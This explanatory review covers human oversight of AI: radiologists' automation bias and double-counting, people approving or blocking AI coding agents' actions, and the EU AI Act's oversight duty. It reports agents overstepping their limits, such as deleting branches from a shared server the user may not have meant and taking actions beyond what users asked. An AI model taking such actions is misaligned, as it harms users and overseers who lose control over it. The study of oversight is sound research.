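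Double-counting can push people in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist put the chance of pneumonia at 80% because of the patch, and the AI gave 40% for the same image. The radiologist then has reason to reconsider the patch and lower the estimate. But 40% is twice the usual rate of 20%, so someone who treats it as separate evidence will go above 80%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the AI's reading as independent moves the estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases. In those cases, seeing the AI's reading made radiologists less accurate.

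The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray, because the instructions said so and a test question checked that they understood. In the demand experiments, telling people which features the algorithm used had improved their forecasts. Here, the same kind of information did not stop the radiologists from double-counting the evidence they shared with the AI.

The evidence for double-counting is firmer than the evidence for underweighting. When the researchers adjusted each radiologist's unaided probabilities to match how often conditions were present, the weights became nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own view. Some of the apparent underweighting may reflect how radiologists use a probability scale. The equation with double-counting still fitted best after the adjustment.

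Other experts may underuse AI for different reasons. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that the main fault in professional-style fact-checking, unlike in radiology, was that the fact-checkers overestimated the accuracy of their own information. Moehring suggested training AI systems to focus on evidence that people tend to overlook, which would reduce the overlap between the evidence each uses.

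Agarwal and colleagues propose dividing the cases instead. Under their best policy for cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI decides some cases alone and radiologists decide most of the others without seeing its reading. If missing a diagnosis is harmful enough, radiologists take part in 51% of cases. The policy assigns each case using the AI's own probability estimate, so it would offer little protection against errors the AI makes with high confidence.

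### Suggestions that were deliberately wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested how radiologists respond when an AI is wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose suggested ratings and presented them as coming from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

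| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these ratings right. That group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow AI suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

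These figures compare readings made with correct AI suggestions to readings made with incorrect ones. Because they don't include readings made without AI, they don't show exactly how many mistakes the suggestions caused. The suggestions were also wrong for 30% of the 40 mammograms, which is a high error rate, and the radiologists were not treating real patients.

A later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), does include readings without AI. Nine readers each examined the same 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, once with AI markings and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked something harmless, such as an unusual but normal branching of a vessel.

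Inexperienced readers called 63% of the scans with false alarms unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60% to 47%. For very experienced readers, it was 63% with and without the AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that long experience fully protects readers from being misled.

A wrong AI suggestion might change how doctors manage a patient even when their diagnosis is right. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a breast-imaging simulation in which residents (doctors in specialist training) saw some wrong AI interpretations. The researchers scored the residents' diagnoses and management recommendations separately, and counted a response as automation bias if either matched the AI's wrong suggestion. A hospital that checked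 only diagnoses would miss mistakes in management.

Residents' explanations in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) suggest that people do not always follow an AI blindly. When residents changed a mammogram rating, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as often said they trusted it more than their first judgment. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI.

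Experienced doctors still need help. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), a study of collapsed lungs, AI help improved emergency medicine specialists' results on subtle cases by 42.6 percentage points. Citing earlier research, the study also argues that junior doctors gain the most from correct alerts and may suffer the most from incorrect ones.

### Disagreements in a real hospital system

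In everyday practice, radiologists have become more willing to accept an AI's findings over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 389 radiologists and about 117,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs at an American hospital system. The AI marked each scan as positive or negative for a clot and moved the positive scans to the front of the queue. Radiologists agreed with 97% of its negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results in the first year and 12% in the second.

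The fall could mean that radiologists learned when the AI was right, or that they stopped checking it carefully. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many of its positive results were wrong. Earlier research on similar tools found that they detect 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of scans without one. If 15 of every 100 patients had a clot, a tool with those rates would flag about 13 of them, along with 12 of the other 85 patients. Nearly half of its positive results would be wrong, so radiologists who rejected only 12% would accept many false ones. This hospital's tool may be much more accurate, in which case 12% could be about right.

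Patients died at about the same rate after the hospital introduced the AI, but death rates are too crude a measure to settle the question. Follow-up scans don't settle it either, since only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days, and treatment may have dissolved some clots before the scan.

Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them. Their experience had no clear relationship with how often they agreed with the AI. Experience had helped people resist errors in the mammography and aneurysm experiments, but the rate of agreement in a hospital doesn't separate good decisions from bad ones.

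### Does it matter who looks first?

Anchoring could explain the conflicting results. Radiologists who form a view before seeing the AI's reading would give it too little weight, and those who see it first would give it too much.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's readings along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a diagnosis first, then saw the AI's readings and could change their answers.

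| Result | Saw the AI's reading at once | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The two accuracy rows cover only the findings on which experts were expected to agree most. People who judged before seeing the AI's readings revised only 5% of their answers that conflicted with the AI's. That was probably too few, because overall the AI was right 94% of the time and they were right only 90% of the time. The group that saw the AI's readings from the start was right 91% of the time.

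All three differences are in the direction the explanation predicts, but they are small, and the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. For findings that needed urgent care, the order barely affected how often people reported what the AI had flagged.

The chest X-ray experiment provides little support for the explanation. In its first two versions, radiologists saw the AI's probabilities alongside the X-ray, but their accuracy did not improve. In the third, they assessed every patient without the AI before seeing its readings, yet the readings changed their assessments about as much as in the first version.

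A better explanation is that the studies measure different things. Agarwal and colleagues examined whether, across all cases, radiologists gained as much from the AI as they could have. The steep falls in the mammography experiment come only from cases where the suggestion was wrong, and giving a wrong suggestion any weight does harm. A radiologist can therefore give an AI too little weight overall and still make particular mistakes by following it.

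The mammography results seem to show both faults. If the accuracy rates in that experiment apply to the final 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group rated 62% of them correctly, the moderately experienced group 64% and the very experienced group 71%. Copying every suggestion would have produced 70% correct ratings. The two less experienced groups followed most of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the right ones.

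The form of the advice may matter too. The mammography readers first saw ten correct examples, which built up their trust, and then saw a single category that they could adopt. The chest radiologists had to combine two probabilities. These experiments did not vary such features separately, so the effect of each remains uncertain.

### When the AI contradicts a firm belief

A July 2026 experiment shows that forming a view first does not always make people cling to it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 members of the American public each looked at 160 photographs of faces. For each one, they gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then revise their answer. The AI was right 76% of the time. People were right 62% of the time before seeing its advice and 66% afterwards, so on average they would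 have done better by copying it.

People changed their answers most when the AI contradicted a belief they held strongly:

| First belief that the person was over 21 | AI's recommendation | Average change, in percentage points | Change under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | +29 | +4 |
| About 45% | Over 21 | +8 | +24 |
| About 55% | Under 21 | −8 | −32 |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | −20 | −7 |

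The last column is a rough calculation from the AI's accuracy on each age group. It takes people's first beliefs at face value and treats the AI's recommendation as independent evidence, although both were based on the same photograph. By this measure, people adjusted their beliefs too much when they had been nearly certain and too little when they had been unsure. They hardly adjusted when the AI agreed with a strong belief.

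The large changes may still have been sensible, because people can be overconfident. Suppose that people who put the chance that a person was over 21 at 2.5% were right about only 80% of those faces. The true chance would then be 20%, and the AI's recommendation should raise it to about 41%, so the average final answer of 32% would be too low.

The researchers told half of the participants how accurate the AI was, including for each age group, but this barely changed how people revised their answers. People may have responded more to the surprise of being contradicted than to the strength of the evidence.

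A similar reaction could explain why the AI's readings made radiologists less accurate when they had been confident that a condition was absent. If their confidence was usually justified, even a modest move towards the AI would reduce their accuracy. How much a person gains from an AI may therefore depend on how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Martin found that, among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely improved more with the AI. Each standard deviation in how closely the two matched was associated with about half a percentage point more improvement, which is small but about as large as the average gain.

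## People supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. The person supervising it has to find a faulty action in a long series of them, and can usually only allow an action or stop it. Supervisors rarely have a number to adjust, unlike a radiologist who doubts an AI's reading and can lower a probability from 80% to 60%.

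For a single action, the share corrected is therefore either 0 or 1. A planner who removes half of a forecast's error prevents some of the resulting harm, but a reviewer who approves the deletion of a database prevents none of it. Timing also matters more, because an agent may act within seconds and build later steps on the result, while a planner can change a forecast at any point before the order goes out. If a reviewer notices at step 10 that step 3 was wrong, steps 4 to 9 may be wrong as well.

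The faulty action may also look like what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A reviewer who checked only that the command deleted old branches would have approved it.

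### A scientist and five agents

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) records in unusual detail how one person supervised agents. In three sessions totaling more than 50 hours at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, a scientist and a team of agents used X-rays to map how nanoparticles had arranged themselves in thin films.

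The scientist set goals in plain language, and a Team Lead agent turned them into tasks for four specialist agents. The Operator ran the instrument, the Analyst processed the X-ray images, and a third agent used a statistical model to choose where to measure next. The Writer produced reports and live plots. Each measurement influenced the choice of the next, so one mistake in the analysis could send the instrument to the wrong part of the sample. The scientist sent 16% to 19% of the messages but wrote less than 1% of the text.

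The researchers planted no errors. They kept every message and later used a language model to search for corrections, meaning messages that showed an earlier claim or action to be wrong. For each correction, the model traced who had introduced the error, who caught it first and who reported fixing it. Each link it traced counted only if at least two of three separate checks confirmed it. This produced 392 corrections. A person checked 21 of them in full and agreed with 18, and two models from another company agreed with 84% and 79% of all 392. Some of the attributions are therefore probably wrong.

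The table shows who caught the specialist agents' errors:

| Session | Errors | Agent that made the error | Another specialist | Team Lead | Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 8 | 1 | 12 | 3 (12%) |
| 2 | 64 | 14 | 11 | 31 | 8 (12%) |
| 3 | 57 | 17 | 2 | 23 | 15 (26%) |

The table includes only errors that somebody caught, so these percentages are not detection rates. If everyone missed another 57 errors in the third session, the scientist caught 13% of the total instead of 26%. A low percentage also doesn't show that the scientist was careless, because agents caught most of the errors first, perhaps before the scientist had a chance to see them.

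The rise to 26% probably has more to do with the kind of work than with better supervision. In the first two sessions, about a third of corrections concerned scientific questions or methods of measurement, and most of the rest concerned software and coordination. In the third session, 53% concerned science or methods, which the scientist was better placed to judge. Better supervision should also have raised the share of the Team Lead's errors that the scientist caught, but that share went from 23% to 5% and then 17%.

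Luthra and colleagues did not test these explanations, and the numbers are small. Three errors out of 24 is consistent with a true share anywhere from 4% to 31%, and the rise in the third session is only slightly larger than chance might produce.

### What the scientist noticed

The researchers do not report how often the scientist caught each kind of error, but in their examples the scientist mostly caught problems that were visible in the results. In one case, a setting was supposed to let the agents take measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The Team Lead had confirmed that the setting was correct, but the scientist saw on a plot that all the measurements lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting had no effect, and the agent that chose the measurement positions had to correct its code.

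The scientist also noticed that measurements were drifting towards the wrong one of two packing patterns, and that the software had fitted orientations to images with no valid peak. Someone who knows what the sample should look like can spot such errors without reading any code.

The agents were better placed to catch slips they could check against files and logs. They caught 19 of the 21 errors the scientist introduced, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. The scientist and the agents therefore seem to have caught different errors, which is a better reason for keeping a person involved than the percentages in the table. But the study covers one scientist, one instrument and one agent system, and other teams may divide the work differently.

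### How developers check an agent's work

Software developers have more experience supervising agents than most people. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started, by listing things it must not delete, settling on a plan with it and splitting the work into small tasks.

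Few of them watched the agent while it worked. Those who did mostly glanced at its log, or became suspicious when a task took unusually long. Even when they spotted a problem, they could not always redirect the agent. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Developers did most of their checking after the agent had made its changes. They read the changes file by file, ran tests or asked another language model to review the code. They checked more carefully when the code would become part of a larger system, and one developer read and approved every line of such code. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

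Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used in these reviews. Some judged the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some took passing tests as proof the code was correct. Many skimmed summaries, explanations or function names. Developers also tended to trust the agent on subjects they knew little about. One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

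Each shortcut saves time but misses certain errors. The 0.01 mm setting in the X-ray experiment shows the risk of relying on a plan, because the instrument did something else even though the intended setting was right. Tests catch only the problems someone thought to test for, and an agent that misunderstood a request may write tests that fit its misunderstanding. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the riskiest of the four, because the developer has little chance of noticing a mistake later. One developer gained confidence when two agents gave similar answers, but their agreement is weak evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

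Review was hardest when agents produced a lot of code. Developers found this code slower to read than their own, and one spent considerable time working out how to change a font size. Asking the agent to fix a problem created more work because the agent might change other parts of the code, so the developer had to review everything again.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Agents have since worked for longer without stopping. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cut-off for the longest 0.1% of these stretches rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, although the median stretch still lasted about 45 seconds.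 Glancing at the log is a poorer safeguard when the agent has taken hundreds of steps.

### What approval rates can and can't show

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier figure was 93%. The company suggests that many users approve by reflex, which may well be true, but a high approval rate alone doesn't show it.

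Suppose 10 out of every 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful reviewer who rejects those 10 and 20 doubtful ones approves 97% of requests, the same share as a reviewer who rejects 30 at random and usually stops none of the harmful ones. The careful reviewer's approval rate is this high because nearly all the requests are safe.

A reviewer can have a very high approval rate and still be good at detecting harmful actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated reviewer at OpenAI approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside an agent's normal limits. The reviewer also rejected 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far, for example by deleting data irreversibly.

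Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of the agent's plans that users reject. This suggests that people push back when they have something substantial to judge. But a user may reject a safe plan just because they want something different, so the two figures don't measure the same kind of care.

Approval rates also leave out everything that users let an agent do without asking. Anthropic found that new users turned off all approval requests in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of approving each step. In 17% of interruptions, the user stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, not because of an error.

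### Tests with known bad requests

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent. In each session, it replaced one of the agent's requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, and the rest approved it.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. People may stop reading as a session goes on, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

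The result probably understates how well people would do at work. The testers were in a test environment and had none of their own code at risk. Anthropic also published the figures while announcing that an automated check would replace most requests by default, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. But the failure rate is so high that real users could do several times better and still miss most dangerous commands.

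People did better in an experiment with more obvious everyday consequences. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these.

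Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

Some participants may have approved an extra action because they liked it, rather than because they missed an error. Excessive actions were also far more common than they would be in ordinary work, where one request in several hundred might be dangerous, and this may have kept participants alert.

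Repeated approvals can also be a poor guide to what a user wants. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and surveyed another 115. How closely participants checked the agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. The researchers warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may be a sign of fatigue. If a system stopped asking about commands that a tired user kept approving, it would keep acting on that user's poor decisions.

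### Missed errors and partial corrections

With agents, missing an error seems to be a larger problem than correcting it too little. In the X-ray experiment, 246 of the 392 corrections required a change to something such as code or a setting, and the rest only required someone to change their mind. The messages record a fix for 234 of the 246 (95%). The scientist made only one of these fixes, so pointing out a problem was usually enough to get an agent to deal with it. Some of the fixes may have been incomplete, but most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test got no correction.

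That test recorded only whether people approved the command, so some testers may have noticed the danger and approved it anyway.

Reviewers can under-adjust by stopping one action but leaving a bad plan in place. Suppose an agent decides to speed up a website by deleting old customer records. Rejecting the first deletion prevents one loss, but it may not make clear whether the user objects to deleting that file or to deleting any records. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software let users distinguish between rejecting an action and ruling out an approach.

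Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and stop actions that the task needs. This was not a serious problem in Yan's experiment, where agents completed most of the required actions whichever method people used. Anthropic does not say how many safe commands its testers rejected, so it is unclear whether the few who stopped the dangerous one were good at recognising danger or just rejected more requests.

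People might notice more problems if agents asked for approval less often. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its models take for business customers and other developers are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An organisation could require approval for those actions and let people review the rest afterwards. A plot like the one that exposed the 0.05 mm grid may be more useful for that review than a list of commands, though none of these studies compared the two.

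## The European Union's rule that people must oversee high-risk AI

Human oversight is becoming a legal duty for AI systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that select job applicants, mark exams or decide who can get a loan, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The duty, set out in Article 14 of the Act, falls mainly on the *provider*, the company that develops the system. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must choose competent people to oversee it and give them training, authority and support.

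### What Article 14 requires

According to the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. "As appropriate and proportionate", overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
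- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

Article 14 sets no minimum success rate for overseers. An override button may satisfy the fourth point even if people mostly use it to override correct outputs.

A stop button is also of little use if the overseer has no time to press it. In 2018, a self-driving car in the United States alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Walter notes in The Parliament Magazine that the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes, long enough for the operator to become complacent. Overseers also can't count on a system to alert them when they need to step in. Most systems can't accurately assess their own limits,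 according to *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025), the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of a report by the EU's data protection supervisor.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of its worst harm.

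### When the duty applies

As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) began the process of postponing it, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates a few days before the deadline:

| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
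|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, exam marking and remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

According to the regulation, the delay happened because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities.

Many systems will have longer to comply. If a system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, they cover it only once its design changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new copies of the unchanged system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but a private company's hiring tool has no such deadline.

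The 2026 regulation left Article 14 unchanged but weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Decisions made solely by automated means

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right under Article 22 to avoid fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent.

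Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if no person took a real part in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the system. A bank that automatically refuses loans may fall under Article 22. If an employee approves each refusal, Article 22 may no longer apply, but the bank may still have duties under the AI Act.

This gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. Regulators have tried to prevent this by requiring meaningful involvement. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on the GDPR, treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks meaningful human intervention. But "meaningful" is hard to define. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, finds that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight and on how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

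### Green's objection

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules like these depend on an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for meaningful human involvement.

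Green first objects that little evidence supports any of these approaches. People often follow bad recommendations and override good ones. Judges in several American jurisdictions, for example, often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing. Explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. That persistence is a problem for Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the bias.

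The second objection is that oversight rules make bad systems look safe and shift the blame when those systems fail. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology blamed the people who had used it. So did the police chief, who had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks responsibility lay mainly with the companies and police leaders who had chosen to use such a system.

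Article 14's two-person check would not have made that system reliable. Suppose it produces 100 matches, of which 96 are wrong. Two officers check each match independently, and each confirms 30% of the false matches and rejects 5% of the true ones. Both officers would confirm about nine false matches (96 × 0.3 × 0.3) and three or four true ones (4 × 0.95 × 0.95). About 70% of the matches that passed both checks would still be wrong.

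Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. If an algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with human oversight.

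The point about blame holds even where oversight works well, because overseers rarely choose the system. But Green goes too far in arguing that an algorithm should be improved or abandoned if it needs many overrides. Reviewers sometimes need to override a model because they know something that is hard to put into it, such as what a caller said to a child-protection hotline. Green's proposal also leaves out private companies, which Article 14 covers, and public approval would be hard to apply to them.

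### Testing oversight before relying on it

Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, replies that oversight sometimes works, citing the call workers in Allegheny County who overruled many wrong scores. Whether it works depends on the task, the AI system, the information available and the overseers' expertise. Walter therefore wanted the AI Act to require a test for every high-risk use. Walter also wanted overseers to get feedback on past decisions where possible, because people in Walter's experiment did not learn to correct a poor algorithm without it.

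Green explicitly rejects simply abandoning human oversight, although Walter presents Green as wanting to abandon it altogether. Both want evidence that oversight works before anyone relies on it. The main difference is that Green would also require public approval.

In its simplest form, Walter's test compares the results of decisions under oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. A single comparison can hide important failures, so a useful test would report several measures:

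| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of bad outputs that overseers stop or change |
| False alarm rate | Share of sound outputs that overseers stop or change |
| Share corrected | How much of an error overseers remove when they change a number |
| Detection rate for extreme errors | Share of the rare, most harmful outputs that overseers stop or change |

How much of an error an overseer corrects matters, because noticing the error may not be enough to fix the outcome. Suppose an AI system gives an exam 20 points when it deserves 60, and the pass mark is 50. An overseer who raises the score to 40 has corrected half the error, but the student still fails.

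Extreme errors need their own detection rate because, when they are rare, missing them barely lowers the overall rate. An overseer who catches 95 of 98 minor errors and neither of two extreme ones has an overall detection rate of 95%.

Testing whether overseers catch extreme errors is also hard because such errors are rare. If overseers catch 10 out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Even catching all 20 would not prove that they are reliable, since someone who misses one in seven would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time. A test with 200 errors would narrow the uncertainty to about seven percentage points either way, but if 20 in every 10,000 outputs are extreme errors, collecting 200 would take 100,000 outputs.

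Testers can get results sooner by planting errors, but if they plant too many, overseers may become more alert than they would be at work. One solution is to scatter a few planted errors through months of ordinary work and make sure that any the overseers miss do not take effect. Testing only before a product goes on sale is also weak because the provider can recruit careful testers and give them plenty of time, while the deployer's staff may have hundreds of cases to clear by the end of the day.

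Walter gives two answers about what should happen if oversight fails the test. The policy brief says that nobody should rely on the oversight, and that the law should be able to limit or prohibit it. The article for The Parliament Magazine says that if overseers can't prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in its current form. The right answer depends on how the system performs alone. The organisation should drop the review if the system is safe and reviewers make it worse, but it should drop the system if it is unsafe and reviewers can't fix it.

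### Ten thousand decisions

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 20 are extreme errors and the rest are sound. A reviewer catches half of the errors but also wrongly stops 5% of the sound decisions.

| | Stopped | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme errors | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Sound decisions | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| Total | 509 | 9,491 | 10,000 |

Only about 2% of the decisions that the reviewer stops are errors, because sound decisions outnumber bad ones 499 to 1. The reviewer still does better than chance, catching ten of the 20 errors. Someone who stopped 5% of decisions at random would catch about one.

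The review lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 94.9%, but it may still be worthwhile. It prevents ten extreme errors but wrongly stops 499 decisions, so it does more good than harm if an extreme error is more than about 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. That condition is easily met if a false alarm only delays a payment by an hour. It is much harder to meet if the reviewer's decision is final and each false alarm denies someone a benefit. At two minutes per decision, the review would also take 333 hours, or about 33 hours for each error caught.

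The example also shows why it is risky to judge oversight by how often people disagree with the system. Green notes that some guidance on the GDPR treats decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. A perfect reviewer would agree with this system 99.8% of the time, so pressure to disagree more often than that would push reviewers to stop sound decisions.

Telling the reviewer to be stricter would catch more errors, but at a high price. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe monitoring as *signal detection*, in which overseers gather clues until they have enough evidence to act. In the standard model of signal detection, bad decisions look more suspicious than sound ones on average, but the two overlap. Reviewers choose how suspicious a decision must look before they stop it. If suspicion follows a bell curve with the same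 spread for both kinds of decision, the reviewer in this example faces these choices:

| Extreme errors caught | Sound decisions stopped |
|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | about 100 |
| 10 of 20 | 499 |
| 18 of 20 | about 3,600 |

The reviewer can avoid this trade-off if bad decisions are made easier to recognise. If better information doubled the average difference in how suspicious bad and sound decisions look, the reviewer could catch 19 of the 20 errors while still stopping only 499 sound decisions.

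A second review can also help. Suppose a colleague with more time reviews the 509 stopped decisions, upholds 90% of the correct stops and reverses 95% of the false alarms. Nine of the ten errors caught stay stopped, and the number of wrongly stopped decisions falls from 499 to about 25. The real gain would probably be smaller, because sound decisions that looked suspicious to one reviewer will often look suspicious to another. The colleague also never sees the ten errors that the first reviewer approved.

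### What the duty asks of staff

Overseeing a system is a different job from doing the work it automates, and people may not know how to make the change. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 people who had grading experience in computer science or psychology. An AI system had marked two exercises with 41 answers each, and participants had 20 minutes to check the marks, or about 15 seconds per answer.

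Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and realised they could not finish. One participant said the exam layout had brought back old marking habits. Afterwards, participants suggested checking only some of the answers, such as those with zero or full marks, or those where a harsh mark would make a student fail. Some focused on the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which is a poor way to find serious errors.

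Regrading may be reasonable, since people who form their own view first have something to compare with the output. But it removes most of the time savings that led the organisation to use AI. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many wrong marks participants found, so the workshops can't show which approach works best.

One participant felt bad about taking points away, and another reasoned that a mark that is too high does the student no harm. Overseers who think this way may correct marks that are too low but leave marks that are too high.

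The participants then designed screens for the job. They wanted to see how confident the AI was, sort answers by type and know exactly what they were responsible for. Two groups left out the button for accepting each mark so that overseers would not feel they had to regrade everything. This saves time, but the organisation can no longer tell whether an overseer checked a mark.

Gaube and colleagues say that overseers need access to the relevant information and must be able to notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention that is practical in the time they have. Employers can easily undermine these conditions, for example by setting productivity targets that reward quick approval. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025) reports similar advice from the EU's data protection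 supervisor, which says overseers should be able to act independently without fear of repercussions.

The supervisor has since turned its advice into a checklist (EDPS, 2026), which calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risks to people are high and accepts lighter checks elsewhere. The checklist is for EU institutions, but the law firm DLA Piper recommends it to companies preparing for the AI Act.

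One person checking one output at a time can't provide all the oversight an AI system needs. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report for one patient, a developer might look for a decline in accuracy across thousands of scans, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to retrain the system. The developer could catch a fault that looks minor in any single case.

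Adding overseers can also leave nobody feeling responsible. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring example with two official overseers, each of whom might assume that the other would catch a problem. The two-person check on biometric matches could have the same weakness, although requiring the two people to verify each match separately should help.

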